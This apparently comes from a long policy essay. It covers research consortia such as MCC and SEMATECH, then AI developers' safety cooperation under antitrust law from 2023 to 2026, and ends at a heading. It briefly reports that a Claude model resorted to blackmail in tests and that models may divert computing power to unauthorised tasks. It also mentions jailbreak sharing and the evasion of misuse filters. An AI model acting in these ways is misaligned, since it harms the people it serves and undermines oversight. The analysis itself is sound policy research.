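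Some of MCC's research was not what members needed. From 1985 to 1988, MCC used the programming language LISP in 70 per cent of its chip-design software, but no member adopted the language. Honeywell's Leonard Weisberg said his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it". NCR prepared better to use the results, regularly sending visiting scientists to look for technology it could use. For five years, a man who had spent twenty years in industry ran MCC's most productive division, which worked on connecting and packaging chips.

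Inman's successor, Grant Dove, shortened the research timetables. Member companies also put their product-division managers in charge of dealing with MCC, hoping these managers would use what they were paying for. The managers asked for results within one to three years. The next chief executive, Craig Fields, arrived in 1990 and began to assess each programme as a separate profit centre. Staff turnover rose from 3 per cent a year under Inman to 20 per cent under Dove and 30 per cent in 1990. It settled at about 17 per cent after MCC let researchers start companies to sell technology that members did not want.

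Cassiman argues that members' neglect had been useful because it gave researchers freedom, which attracted talented people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project is worth $20 million if the members choose it and $10 million on average if the researcher does. A company that owned the whole laboratory would pay up to $10 million to find out which project was best. One of ten equal members would pay at most $1 million, because it would get only a tenth of the benefit. Members therefore interfere less than a single owner would, and talented researchers are more willing to join.

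This is a good explanation of how MCC could hire better people than its members offered. The turnover figures also fit this explanation, although shrinking budgets would have driven people away too. But low turnover shows that researchers liked working at MCC, which is a poor measure of what members got for their money. Under Cassiman's own assumptions, members lose something whenever a researcher picks a project they would not have chosen, and this loss seems to have been large at MCC.

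MCC's four original programmes were the ones with the most support among 19 proposals, so members were not using it to offload unwanted projects. Their worst contributions were the people they offered, many of whom Inman refused. Members hurt MCC more by keeping their real problems to themselves, because its researchers then had to guess what would be useful.

### Whose agenda?

SEMATECH's shift from manufacturing processes to equipment suppliers disappointed its smaller members. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that critics called the change evidence of failure, though many industry executives thought SEMATECH was now on the right track.

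By the middle of 1992 Micron had announced that it would leave, and it was the only member not to answer a GAO survey that year. Disappointment with the agenda is a plausible reason, especially as Micron was one of the smaller members, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The fees may have mattered too. Most of the executives GAO interviewed at ten chipmakers outside SEMATECH said their companies were too small to afford the minimum fee. Five of the ten still thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's position at least moderately.

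Large members could be dissatisfied too. In 1998 Motorola gave two years' notice that it would leave SEMATECH unless the consortium's research moved closer to Motorola's interests, according to Tech Monitor. Motorola was paying $20 million a year and had 20 staff on site. A consortium has to take such a threat more seriously than one from a member that pays the minimum, so its agenda is likely to shift towards what its largest members want. Small members can then end up paying for research they would never have chosen.

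### Compounds left on the shelf

Drug companies own many compounds they tested in people and then dropped, often because the compounds did not work well enough against the intended disease. In December 2011 AstraZeneca offered 22 of its own to British academics through the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public research funder. The following year the MRC committed about £7 million to 15 projects. Eight were to test compounds in patients, and the other seven were laboratory or animal studies.

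The NIH started a similar American programme in 2012, in which eight companies offered 58 compounds. In 2013 it awarded $12.7 million to nine projects. One project tested saracatinib, which AstraZeneca had developed for cancer, in 159 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. The trial's main measure was the decline in how much glucose their brains used, which saracatinib had not slowed after a year. Neither programme appears to have produced an approved drug.

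The companies were offering compounds they did not want, but this was much closer to salvage than to dumping, because academics applied only for the ones they thought they could use. The companies had also already paid for early safety tests, which a university could rarely afford. Most drugs fail in patients, so the saracatinib result doesn't show that the compound was worthless when AstraZeneca offered it.

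It is harder to say whether the companies held back their most promising shelved compounds. They had some reason to include good ones. AstraZeneca, for example, kept its rights in the compounds themselves and could profit if a new use worked. However, the programmes provide little evidence about sharing between rivals, because each company dealt with a public funder and academics and did not have to show its unpublished data to competitors.

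### Paying an outsider to do the research

A consortium can avoid weak contributions by asking members only for money. A reluctant member may send a researcher nobody else wanted, but its money buys as much research as any other member's. Majewski (2004), in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D*, examined whether direct rivals prefer this arrangement to working side by side. She read the contracts of 142 joint ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act. Nearly half paid an outsider to do most of the research, and only about one in seven let researchers move between the member firms.

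Majewski measured rivalry with an index that reaches 1 when all members have the same main line of business. Four firms divided evenly between two industries score 0.5. She estimated that a rise of 0.24, a typical difference between ventures, increased the chance of outsourcing from 47 per cent to nearly 72 per cent. Rivals were also less likely to exchange staff.

The jump to 72 per cent probably overstates the effect, because it seems to leave out her finding that rivalry matters less as a venture gets larger. In the estimate with the most controls, the effect of rivalry on outsourcing disappears at about five members, while the average venture had almost seven, so the result is most convincing for small groups of direct rivals. The sample is also limited, since only about 15 per cent of registered ventures had filed their contracts.

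Majewski thinks rivals outsource research so they can split the cost without teaching each other anything or worrying that a partner will do less than its share. This is plausible and resembles what MCC did when it hired outsiders, but at MCC, people who had not done the research were slow to use it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* argues that firms must do some research of their own to absorb what a consortium discovers. A firm that cuts its own research to pay for outside work may therefore save money but be unable to use the results.

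### Staff, dues and votes

SEMATECH had much more success than MCC with staff on loan from member companies. GAO reported that they made up about 60 per cent of its technical staff, usually stayed for two years, and were rated "high" or "very high" in quality by members' representatives. Those representatives worked for the companies that had sent the staff, so their ratings are not very reliable. The assignees' own answers are better evidence. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who had returned to their companies over about a year, and almost all said they would have gone again. Thirteen thought the experience had helped their careers.

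A company is more willing to send a good engineer if she will come back knowing something it needs. An engineer at SEMATECH could learn about machines her employer might soon install, which probably made her loan easier to justify than one to a ten-year project at MCC. GAO also thought that senior executives' involvement encouraged engineers to apply. The 300-millimetre initiative later relied on loaned engineers for similar work. Even so, a company might still have sent someone it could spare.

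Minimum contributions are a weaker remedy. A high fee discourages companies that only want to observe, but it also excludes small firms, as SEMATECH's did, while a low fee lets in members with little commitment. NCR paid $100,000 to join MCC's programme on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, although it had never done research on them. Just over a year later, NCR and five other original members had left, according to The Scientist's *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture*. A larger fee might have made them think harder before joining, but a minimum payment cannot make a company send good researchers or describe its real problems.

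Letting members vote on projects should at least keep out work that nobody wants. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, founded in the early 1990s, does this. Its members, mainly oil and chemical companies, work with Honeywell on preventing accidents in plants where operators receive too many alarms at once. Petrick, Echols and colleagues (2006), in *Sustainable Collaboration*, describe how the oil and chemical companies score each proposal high, medium or low. A member must sponsor a proposal before the vote, so at least one company has already said it wants the result.

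The consortium has kept most of its early members, and about 120 plant systems were using one of its alarm tools by 2006. Yet members complained about slow progress, and one left in 2005 because it had seen too few results. ExxonMobil and Shell also ran related projects outside the consortium. Several members believed one such private project had put its sponsor almost five years ahead of the rest. The votes helped members choose joint projects but did not stop a company from keeping a more valuable project for itself.

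Honeywell, which had complained of getting nothing from MCC, paid about two thirds of this consortium's research costs. It could use the results in control systems it sold to the other members. Some of those members came to think their fees were paying for product development that Honeywell should have done on its own.

Whether members use the results is a better test of a consortium's value than its patents or its members' opinions. MCC earned 117 patents, but Honeywell still called its money wasted. SEMATECH applied a version of this test in 1989, when an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH responded by helping those suppliers more. The test is easiest to apply to tools and standards, because a consortium can ask members what they have bought or installed.

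Long-term research is harder to judge by its use. MCC spent ten years on Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense, and in the mid-1990s Texas Monthly could not tell whether it would prove useless or change the world. Low use can also be the members' fault, as when they left MCC's reports unread. For a project like Cyc, it may be more informative to ask whether any member has assigned its own people to follow the work.

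## What AI developers share and what competition law allows, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2023, four of them, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, founded the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium that works on the safety of these models. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research into the models' risks. Direct competitors in other industries have often funded outside research in the same way.

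### Warnings, tests and imitators

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced a voluntary agreement under which companies would warn each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year later, gives examples. A flaw might be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Information about threats includes attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and clues to who is responsible. Worrying capabilities are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

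The Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on requests about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. Only companies that sign the agreement receive the information, although the Forum planned to try sharing some with other frontier developers.

The update does not give the number of warnings, the companies that sent them, or any case in which a company changed a model as a result. Felstead also found very few public details of how the exchange worked. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a jailbreak would help people misuse the model. But outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most serious findings or only those they lose little by sharing.

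OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. Neither had to hand over its tests. The models had already been released, which Felstead considers a shortcoming. Testing before release would be more useful because the developer could still fix what the rival found. But it would also show the rival what the developer planned to release, much as the American car makers learned each other's plans for 1970 models in their joint panel. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, proposed that developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

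In early April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. One way to copy a model is to ask it a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the original. The three companies could compare signs of such copying to help each other, but exactly what they exchanged is not public. On 16 April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the arrangement beyond saying that his division monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

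This cooperation has a safety argument, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but stopping imitators also protects the companies' revenue. The three can strengthen their position against outsiders, as the Japanese chipmakers did when they gained on IBM by sharing results, so they have a strong reason to cooperate even if none of them cares about safety. The Forum's definition of a threat includes attempts to manipulate a model and could well cover copying too, so an organisation that companies set up for safety can serve commercial ends without changing its rules.

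### Plans for a standards body

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The content of the talks is not public.

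One subject was a new standards body. OpenAI said the same day that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

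Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's planned standards authority is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing AI models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody had explained what it could do to a company that broke the rules. The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

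*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same report, adds that the working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. A centre in the Commerce Department already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The body would also decide which models counted as frontier models and so needed assessment. It would probably not include Meta or most developers of open models at first, though it might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry.

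This fear is reasonable even if every standard is only a minimum. A minimum can still keep out a small developer that cannot afford the audit. The founders would also choose the tests their own models had to pass, and might choose ones that suited them.

### Fewer written rules

American developers were making these plans with less official guidance than they would have had a few years earlier. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines dated from 2000 and included two "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration was lawful. One covered partners with no more than 20 per cent of the market between them, and the other covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place.

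Felstead thinks neither zone would have helped frontier developers much. This seems right, because the three companies in the September talks would struggle to name three independent rivals of similar strength. The withdrawal of the guidelines probably hurt developers more by ending the agencies' written promise to apply the rule of reason to any agreement reasonably necessary for a genuine joint project, even an agreement of a kind they would otherwise condemn outright. Companies could still argue in court that the rule of reason should apply to such agreements.

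In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration. The closest official text at the time was their April 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, which said that companies could properly share technical information about threats without raising antitrust concerns. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the statement covered information such as attack signatures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. Most of what the Forum's members exchange resembles this technical information. The names of customers suspected of copying a model would be harder to classify, because they are both evidence of a threat and information about customers.

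### Amodei asks for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of more capable models until safety research could catch up. As the law firm Holland & Knight describes his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could take it further. The limits might also cover the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to build better AI. Eventually, the arrangement would extend to non-democratic countries.

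Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His proposal involved both holding conversations and agreeing on limits, and permission to agree on limits is a much larger request. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

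Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver. He and Amodei may both have been right, because Lehane was describing talks about safety, while Amodei also wanted companies to limit development.

Current and former competition officials were unenthusiastic about a waiver. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, wrote on 14 September that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". The next day her successor, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on a podcast on 19 September that legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation. In remarks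 that Bloomberg reported by 21 September, he mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq reports all four statements.

These remarks are less reassuring than they might seem. Khan and Kanter no longer held office, and Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion. Woodward was in the best position to help, but a meeting falls short of a decision. The officials also seemed most relaxed about sharing information on threats and least relaxed about the slowdown, for which companies most needed a waiver.

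Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. For example, Amodei said that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would not wait for one.

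The plaintiffs must prove an agreement to win, and four companies can each favour a slowdown without one. Courts have refused to treat similar behaviour by rivals as enough to establish a conspiracy. The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, although one chief executive's invitation and another's quick support are somewhat closer to an agreement than rivals silently copying each other.

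### Why a pause is different

When companies share a research result, each can still decide how to use it, when to release its next model and how good to make it. A pacing agreement, in which developers agree to limit how fast they develop or release more capable models, takes away some of those decisions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally judge joint research under the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms, but they usually treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal without weighing its effects, as they do price-fixing.

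Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have a new model ready and could hold it back for six months of safety checks. If both wait, each loses $20 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $50 million and the other gains $30 million. If either releases early, the risk of an accident that damages the whole industry costs each company $40 million on average.

Each company loses less by releasing early, whatever the other does. If its rival waits, it loses $10 million by releasing and $20 million by waiting. If its rival releases, it loses $40 million by releasing too and $90 million by waiting. Both therefore release early and lose $40 million each, although each would have lost only $20 million if both had waited.

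An agreement to wait would solve the problem, but it would also leave customers without a product for six months while making both companies $20 million better off, which is what a court expects of a cartel. The car makers who could have agreed to leave off a pollution control faced similar incentives. Their agreement would have harmed the public by keeping a cleaner product off the market, whereas this one might protect the public from a dangerous product. A court that condemns the agreement outright does not weigh that difference.

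Even under the rule of reason, courts might give little weight to public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. An AI developer could try to avoid this problem by arguing that a safer model is a better product, so a safety agreement improves what customers buy. That argument is easier to make for an agreement to test models jointly than for an agreement to delay them.

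Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk of a pause depends on its form. In their scheme, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides independently, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn the contract as an output restriction. The risk disappears if a law requires the pause.

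The difficult case is one in which each company contracts separately with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. The companies make no direct promises to each other, but a failure at one still stops work at the rest. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor could support an argument for the rule of reason. He compares this to sport, where courts have accepted that rival teams must agree on some rules to have a game. The comparison is rather generous, because a football league cannot exist without common rules, whereas AI companies were already selling models without a common pause.

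OpenAI's charter contains a related promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company can stop competing on its own, but as Felstead notes, the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two might then have an agreement that restricts output.

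A pacing agreement can also limit quality, since customers generally want a more capable model, which is why Roger Alford warned in 2026 about agreements not to improve products. Such an agreement can harm customers even if prices stay the same and every company keeps selling. The German emissions case involved no price-fixing either. But safety is also part of a model's quality, so a delay for safety checks could make a model better overall even if it ends up less capable than it might have been. Antitrust agencies have little experience weighing capability against safety.

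Companies can also reduce the temptation to skip safety checks without committing to release dates. If developers jointly found a way to do six months of checks in one month, each would lose much less time by completing them. Holland & Knight advises that companies that invest together in safety research but set their own timetables are in a much stronger legal position than companies that agree to slow down together.

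### Legal clarity and the incumbents

Felstead thinks joint testing and incident reports would probably survive the rule of reason. He argues for reform because legal uncertainty deters such work, and he cites Anthropic's 2024 request to a government agency for clarity about working together on safety standards.

The companies' conduct since then supports only a limited version of this argument. They signed the Forum's agreement about three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, then continued to expand their cooperation. Uncertainty evidently did not stop them from sharing warnings or testing released models. It may have discouraged deeper cooperation, such as testing each other's unreleased models, but outsiders would have no record of a project that lawyers stopped.

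Felstead suggests several reforms, starting with changes to the National Cooperative Research Act. The Act probably already covers joint work on testing methods, but its main protection applies to companies making or carrying out a contract, which might leave out informal exchanges. Because the Act does not protect limits on what members sell, Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses triggered by a specific safety problem, with a time limit and outside review. This would be a large change to a law that Congress wrote to encourage research, and much would depend on who decided whether a problem was serious enough to justify a pause.

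Another possibility is an exemption for sharing information about risks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them without breaking antitrust law. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar rule for "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk", and Felstead supports it. "Information" is clear enough, but a company might claim that holding back a model counts as "assistance". The institute also proposed letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, which would limit the damage from such a claim.

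The agencies could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines or by answering a company's request for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department explains how it would respond to a particular plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued on 22 September 2026 that existing options gave companies more room than the debate about a waiver suggested, according to the summary of his argument in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Neither guidelines nor a letter would bind a private plaintiff, though a court might find them persuasive.

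The main objection to an exemption is that it would protect the companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote on 13 September that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. On 7 October, Hanley and Rao (2026) wrote in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* that the request for an exemption was a ruse. PYMNTS reported in September that some lawmakers had similar doubts.

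The strength of Ferguson's objection depends on what Congress would exempt. Letting companies exchange jailbreaks would do little to protect the leaders if small developers could join the exchange. A pause among the leaders alone could help their smaller rivals by giving them time to catch up. The leaders would be much safer if regulation also stopped outsiders from overtaking them during the pause. Ferguson was worried about companies that asked for regulation and an exemption together, so his objection is stronger than a general complaint about large companies.

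The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, summarises antitrust specialists' answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, which suggests that the agencies had not yet issued guidance that settled the question. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another would accept guidance but did not want the agencies to weigh competition against other social benefits, which they are not equipped to judge. The Chamber does not name the specialists or say how many replied, so the answers do not show how widely these views are held.

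### The defence bill and two pledges

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, made a narrower proposal in Congress to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Most of this overlaps with what the Forum's members already exchange, and sharing information about data extraction would also protect the companies' revenue. Nothing in the published description would permit a pacing agreement.

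Reports in September differed on how far the proposal had got. Bloomberg's source said the senators' text was already in the annual defence bill, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September only that senators had tried to add it. The Senate had not begun to debate its version of the bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described efforts to add chip export restrictions to the final text.

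The House of Representatives had also voted, as part of the same defence bill, to extend the 2015 cybersecurity law to 2035. The law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. If Congress let it lapse, companies, including AI developers, would lose an existing antitrust exemption while they waited for a new one.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each promised to monitor its own models and pay for an outside audit. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these promises requires a company to delay a model because a rival has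 delayed one. The regular meetings carry more legal risk, and the White House cannot exempt them from antitrust law just by hosting them.

In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and seven other companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, together with six governments. They agreed to allow some independent testing, follow common technical standards, give early warning of danger and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Cohere's willingness to accept common standards suggests that its objection in September was to the waiver and to who would write the rules.

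## Deciding which alignment work counts as precompetitive

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to check that they do. It ranges from lists of test questions that a developer could give away tomorrow to training methods that account for much of a model's appeal to customers. No single rule about sharing could suit both, so a developer has to take each piece of work separately. Four questions help:

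- Does owning it win customers?
- Does it also make models more capable?
- Would disclosing it help attackers or spoil a test?
- Can rivals share it without revealing product plans or agreeing on timing?

### What the questions test

Developers evidently think alignment helps sell models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable and best-aligned system. In one internal test of how models use computers, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with an earlier model to 3.4 per cent with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A business that runs software agents unattended would probably pay for that improvement.

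Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Taken literally, this would put safety work outside precompetitive research. But he also wants rivals to copy Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. Even so, a company known for a practice can keep some of the credit after others adopt it, so it may lose only part of its exclusive advantage by publishing.

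Customers may also be poor judges of safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that buyers know too little about the harm an AI system is likely to cause to adjust what they pay for it. A reader commenting on a 2025 post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, added that a customer cares about failures that affect its own business but has little reason to choose a supplier for reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. This suggests that methods for preventing rare disasters should be easier to share than methods that make a model reliable every day, but the same method often does both. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks raises the customer's bill, and the diversion may also be an early sign of more serious failures.

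The link between alignment and capability is clearest in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers intended the method as an alignment technique, but it also turned language models into useful chatbots, and the revenue funded more capability research. Gains in capability matter even when they give no firm a competitive advantage, because an improvement that every developer adopts may still bring dangerous models sooner.

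Disclosure can help attackers directly, as when someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards. Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model's training data may include the questions, and a good score would then prove little.

The question about plans and timing comes from competition law. Felstead lists both exchanges of alignment methods and agreements to pause development among several forms of collaboration. These two are very different legally, because only an agreement to pause limits a company's freedom to decide when to release its next model.

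Each answer should be considered separately, not added into a score. If rivals cannot discuss a project without disclosing release plans, they should not do it together, though one of them can still publish its own results. If disclosure would help attackers, the details should go only to a closed group or an independent evaluator. Cybersecurity specialists often work this way, publishing general practices and exchanging the details privately. If the work wins customers or adds capability, a firm has to weigh what it would gain by sharing against what it would lose.

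### Eight kinds of work

The table applies the questions to eight kinds of alignment work. The answers are judgements, and individual projects will differ. Interpretability tools help researchers see what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Work | Does owning it win customers? | Does it add capability? | Does disclosure help attackers or spoil tests? | Can rivals share it without revealing plans or timing? | Suggested treatment |
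|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Rarely, since customers buy the model and not the test | A little, by showing developers what to improve | Yes, if the questions enter training data | Yes for released models, but results on unreleased ones reveal plans | Publish methods and keep test questions in a closed group |
| Incident reports | No, and a report may lose some | A little, by revealing what a model can do | Yes, until the developer fixes the flaw | Yes, with product details removed | Warn other developers at once and publish after the fix |
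| Interpretability tools | Seldom so far | Possibly, since understanding a model can show how to improve it | Sometimes, by exposing how a safeguard works | Yes, if researchers use them on open models | Publish tools and review sensitive findings first |
| Training methods that shape behaviour | Yes, because better-behaved models are more useful | Often | Usually not much | Partly, since data and settings can reveal the next model's design | Publish aims and general methods, and weigh the rest case by case |
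| Oversight of models by other models | Somewhat, because customers want agents they can trust | Often, since the same feedback can train a better model | Yes, if the details are specific | Yes, for systems already in use | Publish general results and share details selectively |
| Misuse filters | A little, if they block fewer harmless requests | Hardly | Yes, strongly | Yes | Share in a closed group |
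| Safety cases | Somewhat, for cautious business customers | Hardly | In parts | Only after release, or through an independent evaluator | Publish a redacted version and show evaluators the whole |
| Automated alignment research | Yes, because the same system can speed up product research | Yes, more than any other kind | Possibly | With difficulty, since it shows how fast a firm is advancing | Share findings and let outsiders measure the system |

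Developers already publish a good deal about evaluation. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic released a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. Rivals could act on that argument without seeing Anthropic's own test questions. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their findings when they tested each other's models in 2025, but they did not have to hand over their tests.

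Publishing incident reports can help a company's rivals, even though these reports look like the easiest work to share. Rivals can learn from a report of unexpected behaviour that a model is capable of it, and the company that reports may look worse than one that stays silent. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, news articles vilified the model, according to a commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research*, who thought Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Another commenter blamed the way Anthropic had presented its work. OpenAI and Anthropic both published new reports of misaligned behaviour in the autumn of 2026, and thezvi welcomed them in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, though he found the contents alarming. If every developer reported in the same format, readers could at least compare developers fairly.

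Interpretability tools can be shared without exposing a product. In May 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer, and outsiders could run it on openly available models. Findings from such tools may be more sensitive, because learning how a model works can also suggest how to build a better one.

Developers tend to disclose the aims of their training methods but not the details. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. A rival can learn from it what Anthropic is trying to achieve, but would still have to work out the data and settings that produce it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic was revising its training data and environments to improve alignment. Competitors would probably learn more from those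 revisions than from the constitution.

Kumari reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents. Publishing at that level of detail lets other developers learn what to test for without giving them, or an attacker, a working system. One commenter on the 2025 post thought developers would be reluctant to publish much more. He believed that a large share of their safety research goes into supervising models on work that people can't easily check, and that this research is quite useful for capabilities.

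The case for secrecy is stronger for filters against misuse, since anyone who knows what a filter looks for can try to evade it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons. He said most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI should release more. But a company can keep a filter from the public and still share it with other developers, who face the same attackers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange similar information.

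In August 2026, Anthropic released a redacted report on the risks of its models, which contains much of what a safety case would. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about such documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that the public deserves to know how developers reduce risks, and that independent experts should scrutinise their measures. Redaction is compatible with this if the experts can see what the company removed.

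Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the research themselves, is the hardest kind to classify. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training a model and using it in research meant to make the next generation more capable. The wait applies to models that advance the company's best performance. During that time, staff may use the model for security and safety research if the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, Mynavi News reports. Anthropic therefore has to decide which projects count as safety research, and a project to make AI-written code more reliable could reasonably be classified either way.

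Anthropic has also let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Anthropic disclosed how fast it was progressing without giving rivals the systems that sped up its work.

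### Adding the cost of a rival's accident

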